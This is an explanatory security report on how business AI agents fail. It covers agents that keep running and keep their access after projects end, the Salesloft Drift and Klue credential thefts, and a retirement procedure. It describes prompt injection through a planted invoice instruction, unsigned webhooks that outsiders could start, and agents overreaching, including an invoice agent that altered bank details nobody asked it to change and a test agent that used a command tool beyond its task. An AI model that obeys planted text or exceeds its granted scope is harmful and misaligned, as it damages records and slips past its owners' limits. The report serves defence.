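# How autonomous AI agents fail in businesses: agents left running after projects end and agents that follow the wrong instructions

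## How a workplace agent gets its instructions and its access

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can read information and take actions in other programs. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent can search a mailbox, edit a database record and read the result before taking its next step. Businesses use agents for repeatable office work such as sorting support requests, reviewing code and processing invoices. In a guide for first-time builders, OpenAI divides a workplace agent into a trigger that starts it, a process it follows, and the tools or systems it can connect to.

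An agent needs instructions and access to do this work. Its instructions are in ordinary language and can come from its builder, a colleague, or a stranger's email. Its access usually comes from accounts that a person or department already holds. An agent may keep its access after its project ends, or carry out a request from someone who had no right to make it. Sometimes an agent does more than anyone asked, even when nobody is misusing it.

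### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and of agents generally. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, or context, which is all the text that the model will read. In Codex this includes a system message, definitions of the available tools, the developer's instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user has saved, and finally the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is one action by other software, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so the harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single request can take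 hundreds of calls.

The model reads everything as one growing sequence of text. OpenAI's interface labels each message with a role, with priority falling from system to developer to user to assistant. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the message, but it doesn't stop the model from following an instruction in a document or tool result. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

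A control is more reliable when it sits between the model's request and its execution, because ordinary software runs that step. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted writer of code, whose output the harness must check before anything runs. Even then, the control may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access, applies only to the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

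The harness also supplies the agent's memory as text. Within a run, memory is the history of messages and tool results. Every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once, so when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. A restriction that the user typed early on then reaches the model only to the extent that the shorter version preserves it. Some agents also save notes that later runs load. Many use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages similar to the query and adds the best matches to the prompt. The prompt can therefore include text that somebody wrote months earlier for another purpose.

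Connectors are ready-made links between an agent and services such as Slack or Google Drive. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for digital login, reports that MCP's initial design had no authentication, or way to verify who was calling. The protocol's developers have since added it. Default settings can also give an agent more access than its task needs. When a user of Anthropic's Claude Code sets up a scheduled task in the cloud, the task starts with every connector on that user's account, and the agent can use them to write data as well as read it. The user has to remove the connectors that the task does not need.

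### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent needs a credential before a system will accept its tool calls. The credential is a key, token or password that proves the agent may act in that system, and it also determines whose name an investigator will later find in the logs.

OAuth is the standard that lets a person give an app access to an email or calendar account. The person logs in with the provider and approves a list of permissions, and the provider issues the agent an access token for them. Access tokens often expire quickly, but software can use a refresh token to get new ones with nobody present. Microsoft's documentation for agent developers describes refresh tokens as how long-running background work keeps a user's authorisation. The agent can therefore keep reading the mailbox long after the person has closed the browser.

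Under such a grant, South writes, the other system often logs the agent's call as if the user had made it. The white paper calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, where one field in the token identifies the user who gave the authority and another identifies the agent that used it. An auditor can then tell the analyst's own changes from those the agent made. Some users skip OAuth and give the agent their password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, says this is already common and leaves nobody clearly accountable.

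A service account is an account for software rather than for a particular person. An administrator decides what it can access, and the logs show the account's name. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, builders choose for each app whether each person who runs the agent logs in with their own account or everyone shares one connection. For the shared connection, OpenAI recommends a service account over a personal one. Other people's actions then don't appear under the builder's name, but it is unclear which colleague asked for what unless the agent keeps its own record of requests.

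An API key, a long string that a program sends with each request, is simpler still. NIST points out that a key does not prove identity, since any person or program with a copy can use it. Keys also tend to give broad access to a service's functions, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The receiving system can record which key was used to make a change, but not who held it. A key with no expiry date works until somebody cancels it.

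The newest arrangement gives the agent its own identity and permissions in the company's directory. Audit logs still do not separate agents from other identities by default, according to Microsoft's questions and answers on Entra Agent ID, its system for such identities, although separate identities should in principle make the logs clear. An agent identity appears under the same heading as any other application, and an agent with a user account appears as a user, so an investigator has to look up the identifier to learn whether it belongs to an agent. Sign-in records are easier to search because Microsoft offers a filter by agent type, although an agent's sign-ins may be spread over four different logs. Official guidance in the United States is at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments on what a project should cover, according to its project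 page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence").

Agents also pick up authority that nobody chose to give them. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) models an agent as a model, its tools, the environment where the tools run, and the authority available there. If the environment holds a cloud password for some other purpose, any command the agent runs there can use it. Goel calls this ambient authority and says the risk comes from authority beyond the minimum the task requires.

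An agent may pass part of its job to a sub-agent, which may call another, and the system that receives the final request can identify only the last caller. South proposes narrowing the permissions at every hand-over and making the whole chain verifiable back to the person who began it. For example, an agent with broad rights to analyse company data would give a sub-agent only the right to collect one set of figures. Techniques for this exist, but quickly cancelling a permission all the way down the chain remains a largely unsolved problem.

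### What starts a run

A trigger is whatever starts an agent: a schedule, an event in another system, a person's request, or a call to a web address, known as a webhook. Anthropic's scheduled tasks can have several triggers. For example, one code-review task can run every night, after each software release, and whenever somebody proposes a change.

Triggers can carry text, so an agent needs a rule for what counts as an instruction. In Anthropic's design, the agent treats the prompt its owner saved as its assignment. Text that arrives with a web call comes wrapped in a label marking it as untrusted, and the agent should ignore any instructions inside it unless the saved prompt provides for them. Anthropic's reason is that anyone who obtains the token for the web address can send text. The saved prompt also cannot replace a person's approval of a particular action during the run. A company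 that builds its own webhook has these separations only if it adds them.

Nobody is present to log in when an agent runs unattended, so its access must be set up beforehand, and it often uses the builder's own access. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, a help page for the agent builder Copilot Studio, event triggers can authenticate only with the credentials of the person who built the agent. Before the agent is published, the software displays a warning that users might reach data and systems they should not. In Slack, agents generally rely on shared or builder-configured connections because Slack cannot pause a run while someone logs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Actions that a Claude Code scheduled task takes through its owner's connectors appear under the owner's name.

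An agent may use the authority of someone other than the person asking it a question. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who sets up an agent to answer questions in a group chat. The agent can answer with the officer's access, which includes salaries that most members of the chat aren't allowed to see. No widely used protocol limits the agent to information that everyone in the chat is allowed to see.

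### An invented example: the invoice agent

The agent in this example is invented, but the choices behind it are ordinary. A company has allowed 60 days to move its suppliers to a new purchasing system. An analyst in the accounts department builds an agent to help and is its only owner, meaning the named person responsible for its purpose, access and retirement.

| Part | Set-up | Who or what the logs show |
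|---|---|---|
| Reading | A shared invoice mailbox, through the analyst's OAuth grant | The analyst |
| Writing | Supplier records, with an API key that never expires | The key |
| Starting | Every night, or when other software calls its webhook | The schedule or the web call |
| Ending | No date set | Nothing |

On a normal night, the schedule starts a run and the harness loads the analyst's saved prompt, an instruction to compare new invoices with the supplier records and correct any differences. The model generates a request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search with the analyst's token and adds the text of the messages to the context. The model then generates a request to change a supplier's address, and the harness sends it to the purchasing system with the API key. The purchasing system checks that the key is valid and accepts the change. It has no information about which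 email prompted the change or whether the migration is still under way.

### Four causes behind one wrong record

Suppose a supplier's bank details are wrong, and the log shows that they were changed using the agent's key. A thief with a copy of the key could have left the same entry, but in this example the agent made the change.

The agent may have kept running after its project ended. In that case, the migration finished on day 60, the analyst moved to other work, and the nightly runs continued. In the fifth month, the agent copied an account number from an old message, following a rule that made sense during the migration. The fix is to retire the agent by switching off both triggers and cancelling the key and the OAuth grant, and to set an end date for the next agent when building it. A better filter on incoming mail would not have helped, because nobody sent anything malicious.

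The same error could happen on day 20, when retirement is irrelevant, if an outsider emails an invoice containing an instruction to replace the account number. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent obeys text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. Dehghantanha lists the person who plants the text as a separate class of attacker, one who may never use the agent directly. Protection has to come from how the agent handles outside text and what it is allowed to change after reading it.

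A colleague in sales could also have caused the error. The colleague has no permission to edit supplier records but writes to the shared mailbox and openly asks for the change, perhaps in good faith. The agent makes the change using a key that does have permission. Software that searches for disguised commands would miss this request because it isn't disguised. The set-up lacks a check on whether the sender is allowed to ask for the change. Goel describes the same weakness in agents that serve a whole company, whose users can obtain material through the agent that they could not open themselves, and suggests tokens that never exceed the requesting user's own rights.

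The invoice agent may also have changed the bank details without an attacker involved. In that case, the analyst asked it to correct postal addresses, and it changed the bank details too because those also differed. This is overreach, an action beyond what the agent was asked or allowed to do, with no attacker involved. In a small test by Goel, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a task that required only reading and writing files, but in four of ten runs it used a more powerful tool that runs system commands. Because the test had only ten runs and OpenAI has since superseded the model, it is weak evidence of how often this happens today, but it does show that an agent can use a more powerful tool than it needs without an attacker's influence. Checking who made the request would not have stopped the change to the bank details, because the analyst was entitled to ask for address corrections.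 A tool that can edit only addresses would have stopped it, as would a rule that a second person must approve any change to bank details.

The causes can combine. A forgotten agent still reads its mail, so an outsider can plant an instruction months later as easily as in the first weeks. The company then has to fix both its failure to shut the agent down and the agent's obedience to planted instructions. Narrow access limits the damage in every case. Issuing a new key after finding a wrong record would lock out a thief, but an agent that obeyed one planted invoice can use the new key to obey another.

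## What stays active when a project ends

When the supplier migration finishes, the accounts department files its final report and finance closes the budget line, but neither step stops the invoice agent. Its parts are spread over several systems, and the project plan probably lists none of them.

### What closing the project misses

The agent's two triggers, a nightly schedule and a webhook, are separate settings on the platform that hosts it. The schedule starts a run on day 61 as it did on day 59. If a colleague pauses the schedule, the webhook address still accepts calls, but the colleague could reasonably conclude that the agent is off because the nightly runs have stopped. Pausing the schedule also doesn't stop a run already in progress. That run and any sub-agents it has started can usually finish with the access tokens they already hold.

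Each credential leaves a record in at least two places. The agent's platform stores the refresh token for the mailbox and a copy of the API key. The mailbox provider records that the analyst approved the grant, and the purchasing system records that the key is valid. Whether a request succeeds depends on those last two records, which other companies may hold. Deleting the agent from its platform may remove the platform's copies, but the purchasing system will still accept the key from anyone who has another copy.

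The agent's memory also remains. Over 60 days, the invoice agent may have saved notes for later runs, such as a list of suppliers with their account numbers and a rule to trust the invoice when it disagrees with the database. The notes are now a copy of financial data that nobody oversees. If they are in a shared document store, another agent's search can retrieve the old rule and add it to a prompt for unrelated work.

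Other software may also rely on the agent. Suppose a colleague in procurement built a second agent that calls the invoice agent's webhook whenever a supplier reports a change of address. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that the security vendor Arrakis found similar arrangements among its customers' agents. One agent hands a task to another, which runs under its own credentials and returns the result. In this example, the procurement agent can have supplier records edited without being granted any new permissions. Switching off the invoice agent would break the procurement agent, whose builder may not know that the migration is over.

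### When the analyst leaves

An employee's departure closes some of these routes as a side effect. On the analyst's last day, the IT department disables the analyst's account, and the mailbox provider will often refuse to issue new access tokens under a grant from that account. The API key keeps working because it doesn't belong to any particular person.

| Part of the agent | After the project closes | After IT disables the analyst's account |
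|---|---|---|
| Nightly schedule | Runs | May run or stop, depending on the platform |
| Webhook | Accepts calls | May accept calls, depending on the platform |
| Mailbox grant | Works | Probably fails |
| API key for supplier records | Works | Works |
| Saved notes | Remain | Remain |
| Procurement agent that calls the webhook | Works | May work, with no one to ask about it |

If the platform still runs the agent, each night the agent requests a mailbox search, gets an error and stops. The error report goes to an address that nobody reads. The agent has lost the access it needed for useful work, but it has kept enough access that a webhook call containing the text of an invoice can still lead to a damaging change in the supplier records. The analyst may also have a copy of the key at home.

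Some companies keep a former employee's account open for a few months so that nothing breaks during the handover. The whole agent then keeps working, and its searches appear in the mailbox logs under the former employee's name.

### Why nobody removes it

Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, told Pogorelec that nothing gets removed when people stop using an agent, because "in most companies nobody owns it". Baron sells a product for this problem, but his explanation fits how people build agents. The invoice agent's only owner changed jobs, and the agent had no end date, so nobody was reminded to decide whether to keep it.

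An administrator who finds the agent in month five has little reason to delete it. It wrote to the supplier records the night before, and nobody can say whether the payments team relies on it. If a payment run fails after the deletion, everyone will know who made the decision, whereas leaving the agent alone will probably cause no trouble that week. Caution is even more reasonable because an agent that is still needed, such as one that prepares quarterly tax figures, can look just like an abandoned one for most of the quarter.

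A survey suggests that companies put more work into starting agents than into retiring them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents have clear documentation of what their agents are for and 68% review their permissions. Only 21% have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they fully retire them. The Alliance calls the access that builds up when agents are not fully retired "retirement debt". The Alliance is an industry non-profit, and it surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026.

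Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The respondents were not a random sample of companies, and each could report only what they knew. The 21% figure is probably among the more reliable results, because whether a company has a formal process is fairly clear-cut, although a respondent could be unaware of one in another department.

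In the survey's better-known finding, 82% of respondents reported discovering a previously unknown AI agent at some point in the past year, and 41% said it had happened more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) headed its press release with the claim that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, but some of those companies may since have dealt with every agent they found, and a company that never looks will report none. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the 68% of respondents who were highly confident that they could see which agents they had. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), where an employee can build an agent without asking the IT department.

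### How a forgotten agent does harm

The invoice agent can do damage just by continuing to treat invoices as more reliable than the database, as it did during the migration. Suppose a supplier moves to a new bank and a clerk enters the new account number. That night the agent finds an older invoice in the mailbox and restores the previous number. The clerk corrects it, but the agent changes it back on its next run.

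An outsider can also start the agent. A well-built webhook requires a signature, a code that the sender computes from a shared secret so that the receiver can check who sent the request. Without a signature, anyone who knows the webhook's address may be able to start the agent, and addresses end up in old support tickets, configuration files and the settings of other software. Some of the agents that Arrakis examined would also accept a copy of a request they had already processed, so someone who captured a genuine request could send it again. The damage depends on what the saved prompt allows and whether the agent obeys text that arrives with the request.

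Costs usually build up slowly. The business pays for the model's work on every run, whether or not anyone uses the result. At a hypothetical $2 per run, an agent that runs nightly costs $730 a year, which is too little for most finance departments to notice. If an open webhook triggers the agent, no schedule limits the number of runs, and a thousand calls a day at the same price would cost $2,000 a day.

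A thief who steals an agent's stored credential can use it even when the agent isn't running. The thief sends requests directly to the receiving system, so the agent's prompt, model and harness restrictions make no difference. The largest documented case involving an AI product happened this way.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' questions into sales leads. It needs an OAuth grant to pass the leads to the company's customer database, which is often hosted by Salesforce. Salesloft, the firm behind Drift, therefore held tokens for many other companies' systems.

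UpGuard (2025), which rates vendors' security, summarises the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm Salesloft hired to investigate. An intruder entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, and was active mainly between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user, and later reached Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud, which held the customers' tokens.

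The intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder counted the records in customers' Salesforce databases, exported large volumes of them and searched the exports for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. On 28 August Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

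Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens were for hundreds of online services that customers can connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. The intruder took different data from different firms. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* reports the loss of business contact and sales account information, while Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lost data from customer support cases.

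The intruder used valid tokens and sent requests that looked like Drift's, so there was no need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software. The chat agent did not malfunction either. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, says such attacks often go undetected because the attacker stays within access the organisation has already granted. Okta, which provides login services, escaped because it accepted Drift's connection only from approved network addresses, and the intruder tried to connect from an unapproved one.

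At least one victim, SpyCloud, had stopped using the product. The firm, which sells protection against stolen identities, "was previously a customer of Salesloft & Drift", according to its 27 August statement, *Security incident involving a third-party application* (2025). Its later statement, *Salesloft Drift Incident*, says that SpyCloud cut off the OAuth token linking Drift to its Salesforce data once it learned of the problem, and that the incident had exposed data about its relationships with its customers. SpyCloud did not say when it had stopped being a customer, so the token may have stayed active for weeks or years after the contract ended.

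Three companies were involved, which helps explain how this can happen to a security firm. SpyCloud had a contract with Salesloft. Salesloft stored the token, and Salesforce decided whether to accept it. After the contract ended, the grant stayed valid until someone cancelled it at Salesforce. The invoice agent's mailbox grant works the same way.

### An abandoned prototype at Klue

By one account, a breach at Klue in June 2026 began with a credential left over from an unfinished project. Klue sells market intelligence to sales teams and, like Drift, holds tokens for its customers' databases. On 11 June an intruder added code to Klue's integration service to collect those tokens, then used them to copy customers' Salesforce records. *Cybersecurity Alert*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including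 the password manager LastPass.

Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the affected customers, wrote that the intruder seemed to have got in with "a long-disused but still active credential". Klue had created the credential to test a connection to another company's product, but later dropped the idea. *Забытый доступ из 2022 года* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report, dates that pilot to 2022, which would make the credential about four years old.

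Klue's own statements support part of Huntress's account. In an early statement, quoted in Cimpanu's *Klue breach impacts security firms* (2026), Klue blamed "a compromised legacy credential associated with an integration service". Klue's later *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that outside investigators identified a previously compromised GitHub access token. They could not establish how the intruder obtained it, and the summary does not mention an abandoned prototype. The token could be the leftover credential that Huntress describes, but the summary does not confirm this.

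Klue's former customers also had reason to worry, because Beazley Security Labs (2026), part of a cyber-insurance group, listed organisations with an "active or historical" Klue integration as affected. Huntress found that its stolen data included a file from a payments integration it had installed but never used. The file held only a few harmless fields, such as creation dates. Huntress believes the thieves copied everything the token could reach, regardless of its value.

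Klue revoked its customers' tokens quickly, but Huntress warned that revoking an integration may not be enough and advised companies to consider also ending all open sessions on the affected services. A leftover grant can therefore keep causing problems for a while after someone cancels it.

### How many agents sit idle

Drift and Klue show what a leftover credential can lead to, and an October 2026 study by Arrakis suggests how many agents might have one. The company examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. These dormant agents still had their credentials and connections. Outsiders could start 24% of them through an unsigned webhook, according to the Japanese trade report *AIエージェントの76％が60日以上未稼働、認証情報は有効なまま* (三村, 2026).

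For a company with 1,000 enabled agents in the same proportions, the figures work out as follows.

| Finding | Share | Agents out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not run in 60 days (dormant) | 76% of all | 760 |
| Not run in 180 days | 44% of all | 440, all among the 760 |
| Dormant and startable from outside | About a quarter of the dormant | About 190 (182 at 24%) |
| At least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% of all | 229 |
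| Non-expiring key or token embedded in the configuration | 19% of all | 190 |

The 190 agents with permanent keys may not be the same 190 that outsiders can start. Any agent in both groups would be in the same position as the invoice agent.

People seem to build agents with unsecured triggers at about the same rate whether or not they later abandon them. If Arrakis counts unsigned webhooks as unsecured triggers, as Pogorelec's description suggests, roughly 180 to 190 of the 229 agents with such a trigger are dormant. That is about 80%, close to the dormant agents' 76% share of all the agents in the data. But nobody expects a dormant agent to run, and perhaps nobody would notice if it did.

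Some of the 760 agents are working as their owners intend. An agent that runs once a quarter is idle for more than 60 days during the last month of each cycle, so on a random day it has about a one-in-three chance of counting as dormant. Many quarterly agents run on the same few days, though, so a count taken just before the end of a quarter would include nearly all of them. No quarterly agent stays idle for 180 days, so the 440 agents idle for that long are a better estimate of abandonment than the 760, although a few of them may do yearly jobs.

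Other idle agents may never have been used in a project. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, cites data from Token Security in which 65.4% of deployed agentic chatbots had not been used since their creation, though their credentials were still active. The figure is second-hand and comes from a vendor, but it suggests that many agents are experiments their builders never returned to. It might be easier to persuade owners to delete these agents, since nothing can depend on an agent that has never run.

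The dormancy figure also leaves out agents that keep running after their projects end. Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, so an agent that still runs every night counts as active, even five months after its project closed. The invoice agent would be among the 240. A search for idle agents would miss it, and finding it would require checking whether each agent still has a purpose and an owner.

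Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) is a press release, and Arrakis sells security for agents, so the figures call for some caution too. Its customers may have bought the product because they had many agents or already suspected a problem, so the share of dormant agents at companies in general could be higher or lower. Companies with more agents also have more influence on the percentage, and one customer with a large collection of old experiments could raise it considerably.

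The study also found that 70% of the agents connected to at least one sensitive service, and that 99.4% of those had no verified protection against data loss on that connection. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because Arrakis counts AI and language-model services as sensitive, along with cloud storage and marketing platforms, and agents are built on language models. "No verified protection" may also include connections whose protection Arrakis could not confirm.

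### Documented incidents

The incidents and studies above include no case in which a forgotten agent kept running after its project ended and caused documented harm. The closest is SpyCloud, which had stopped using Drift, an AI product, but lost data because the access it had granted was still active. A thief used the token without involving the agent. Klue is a second case of leftover access if Huntress is right about the abandoned prototype, but that credential belonged to an ordinary software integration. The other firms known to have lost data through Drift count only if they had also stopped using it.

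The Cloud Security Alliance survey has a much higher figure for harm, but it covers AI agent incidents of every kind and does not isolate those involving forgotten agents. In that survey, 65% of respondents, or about 270 people, reported at least one incident in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* lists the consequences as data exposure (61%), disruption to operations (43%), unintended actions in business processes (41%), financial losses (35%) and delays to services (31%). According to the Alliance, no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. That is odd, because most kinds of security incident include many that do no harm, so respondents may have counted only the harmful ones.

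The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that forgotten agents are safe. A company cannot report an incident involving an agent it doesn't know it has, and when a record is changed using an agent's key, the log shows only the key. Investigators may already have attributed some of these incidents to human error or ordinary credential theft. But forgotten agents may also do less harm than the exposure figures suggest, because an outsider has to learn a webhook's address before using it, and many abandoned experiments may lead to nothing worth stealing. Arrakis's figures show how many dormant agents an outsider could start. A count of how many received an unexpected call from outside during those 12 weeks would be a much better measure of the danger.

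## How to retire an agent completely

When the company decides to shut down the invoice agent, it can revoke the agent's credentials so that the mailbox provider and the purchasing system stop accepting them. Deprovisioning goes further and permanently removes the agent's identity and all its access rights. South calls the distinction critical, because an agent with revoked credentials may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which leaves a "dormant but persistent threat".

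### How a revoked agent comes back

A registration is the entry in a company directory, or in a provider's list of approved apps, that holds an agent's permissions. If an administrator cancels the agent's credential but leaves the registration, anyone who manages the registration can issue a new credential and restore every permission the agent had. An intruder with an administrator's account could do this on purpose, or a colleague could do it by accident while fixing the agent's login error.

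Microsoft's Entra directory has separate controls for disabling and deleting an agent identity. Disabling the identity stops it from logging in but keeps all its records, and Microsoft notes that re-enabling it restores its access. Deleting the identity moves it to a recycle bin, where it can be restored for 30 days before the deletion becomes permanent.

Entra agents can also share credentials. Administrators create the agents from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials, while each agent identity holds its own permissions. Deleting one of twenty agents made from the same blueprint removes that agent's permissions, but the credential still works for the other nineteen, so a thief with a copy could keep using it.

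Deleting the blueprint removes all of its agents, but Microsoft warns that the clean-up can start hours or days later. An administrator who needs to stop the agents sooner should disable the blueprint first, which blocks the existing agents. The clean-up should also remove the user accounts that some agents have for email and chat. That removal is worth checking by hand, because a related Microsoft article once contained a leftover note asking engineers to confirm it, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the documentation.

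Sometimes an administrator turns off only the visible part of an agent. Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft's products, has a check for the "half-decommissioned" agent, whose mailbox account is off but whose identity can still obtain tokens. The invoice agent was in a similar state after the analyst left. It could no longer read mail but could still edit supplier records.

### What central deletion does not reach

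South recommends that a company retire an agent much as it would process a departing employee. An administrator deletes the agent's identity in the central identity provider, the system that handles logins for the company's other software. Ideally, the deletion command uses SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many applications. Deleting the identity invalidates its credentials. The identity provider then notifies every connected service, and each one removes the agent from its access lists. The company also deletes any data the agent owned or transfers it to a new owner.

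This would do almost nothing to the invoice agent, because it has no identity of its own to delete. Even if the company had registered the agent in its directory, deleting that entry wouldn't disable the API key, because the purchasing system issued the key itself and doesn't check the directory when a request arrives. Someone has to cancel the key in the purchasing system.

A supplier's portal that gave the agent an account also won't be told that the agent has been retired unless the portal supports such notices and somebody has connected it to the company's identity provider. South reports that current methods work well inside one organisation but have significant gaps when agents use another organisation's systems. The SCIM extension for agents was still an experimental draft in October 2025.

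The company also can't reach copied secrets, such as a key that the analyst kept at home, but cancelling the key where it was issued makes every copy useless.

### The procedure

Retirement is much easier if the company prepares for it when it builds the agent. For the invoice agent, the full procedure would go like this:

1. Name an owner and an end date at creation. The analyst and the accounts manager share ownership, and the agent's access ends on day 60 unless one of them asks for more time.
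2. Tie credential renewal to an active project record. The company replaces the permanent key with one that lasts a week, and the software that renews it first checks that the migration is still open in the project register. The mailbox grant gets the same check.
3. List the agent's credentials, triggers, stored data and dependents. The list includes the mailbox grant, the API key, the nightly schedule, the webhook and the saved notes. The webhook's call log should also reveal the procurement agent that depends on it.
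4. Suspend the agent and watch. An administrator stops any run in progress, pauses the schedule, sets the webhook to refuse calls but log them, and disables the credentials where the systems allow it.
5. Revoke the credentials and rotate any shared secrets. The administrator cancels the grant at the mailbox provider and the key at the purchasing system. If a reporting script uses the same key, it needs its own key first.
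6. Delete the agent, its identity if it has one, and its saved notes, unless someone else needs them.
7. Prove that the old credentials and the webhook now fail.
8. Keep a record of what existed, who approved the retirement, and the test results.

People often put off the list in step 3 until something goes wrong. Help Net Security's *AI is flooding IAM systems with new identities* describes security teams spending hours or days working out who owns a token and which systems depend on it, while the token stays active. It is much quicker to start the list when building the agent and add each new connection to it.

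Revocation comes before deletion because an agent's settings are often the best evidence of what it could reach. If the administrator deletes the agent first, the key may remain valid at the purchasing system with nothing left to show that it exists.

Suspending an agent reveals dependents that the list missed. Suppose the procurement agent calls the invoice agent's webhook only when a supplier moves, and no supplier has moved since the logs began. When the next call fails, the procurement agent's builder complains. The company can then turn the invoice agent back on while the builder finds another way to update addresses. But a suspended agent's key may still work. If the purchasing system can't disable the key temporarily, a thief with a copy can use it throughout the watching period, which is a reason to keep that period short or make the key read-only.

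The test in step 7 starts before revocation, when the tester uses the key to make a harmless request, such as reading one supplier's name, and confirms that it works. After revocation, the same request should fail. Without the first test, a refusal might only mean that somebody mistyped the key. The tester should also try to get a new access token with the old refresh token, and call the webhook. The platform may start a run even if the webhook returns an error, so the tester should check the run history as well.

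The record in step 8 should include the agent's identifier. Old log entries will still contain the identifier after the directory entry is gone, and a year later the record may be an investigator's only way to learn which agent made a change.

### How long access can last

After a project closes, a credential can keep working until it expires or the next effective review removes it, whichever comes first. An agent with several credentials keeps some access until the last one stops working.

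| Arrangement | Longest access after closure |
|---|---|
| Key that never expires, no review | No limit |
| Key that never expires, effective review every 90 days | 90 days |
| One-hour token, renewal stops at closure | 1 hour |
| One-hour token, refresh token still works | Until the refresh token stops working, or the next effective review |

A review every 90 days might not have protected the supplier's bank details. If the migration closed on day 60, just after a review, the next review would fall on day 150, the last day of the fifth month. The agent copied the old account number during that month.

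The reviews have to be effective, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise the agent may approve it for another 90 days, for the same reasons that an administrator leaves it alone. If each review has an even chance of removing the access, and projects close at random points between reviews, the average wait is 135 days (45 days to the first review, plus an average of one failed review at 90 days). The wait then has no firm upper limit. Removing access also takes time once it has been decided. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), a press release on a survey, reports that 24% of organisations took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential even after a possible exposure.

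The one-hour token looks far better, but the figure holds only if renewal stops. If the agent also has a refresh token, E is the life of that token instead. Some providers extend that life or issue a new refresh token with each use. Expiry may then eventually cut off an idle agent, but never one that runs every night and is still changing records. To get the one-hour limit, the company has to make the provider refuse the refresh token when the project closes. The last access token may still work until its hour is up, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has cancelled it.

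An agent can also do a lot in an hour. South gives the example of an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes in seconds, and suggests credentials that allow only a set number of operations. If the invoice agent could make at most 20 changes on one credential, it could damage no more than 20 supplier records before somebody had to renew the credential, no matter how long revocation took.

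### Agents that run rarely but are still needed

Automatic expiry can break an agent that somebody needs. If a quarterly tax agent's credential lapses between runs, the company may not find out until the day the figures are due.

The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026), a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that only 8% of organisations replace more than three-quarters of their non-human credentials every 90 days, while 59% replace fewer than half. Another 15% don't know their rate, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. The article reports SANS's explanation that teams often fear replacing credentials will break service accounts and cause downtime.

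The fear is reasonable. In March 2025, a script replacing credentials at Cloudflare put the new ones in a development environment instead of the live one, causing a 67-minute outage.

The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations "fail to rotate the majority" of these credentials every 90 days, a figure that is easy to misread because it counts everyone outside the 8%. If the published percentages are answers to one question, the 92% includes the 15% who don't know and about 18% who replace between half and three-quarters of their credentials. The survey covered more than 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, and 85% of respondents were in the United States. Sponsors paid for the research but had no part in its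 design or analysis.

These figures show that companies avoid replacing credentials. They don't measure how often expiry breaks an agent that is still needed, and they cover all kinds of service accounts and API keys, not just those used by agents.

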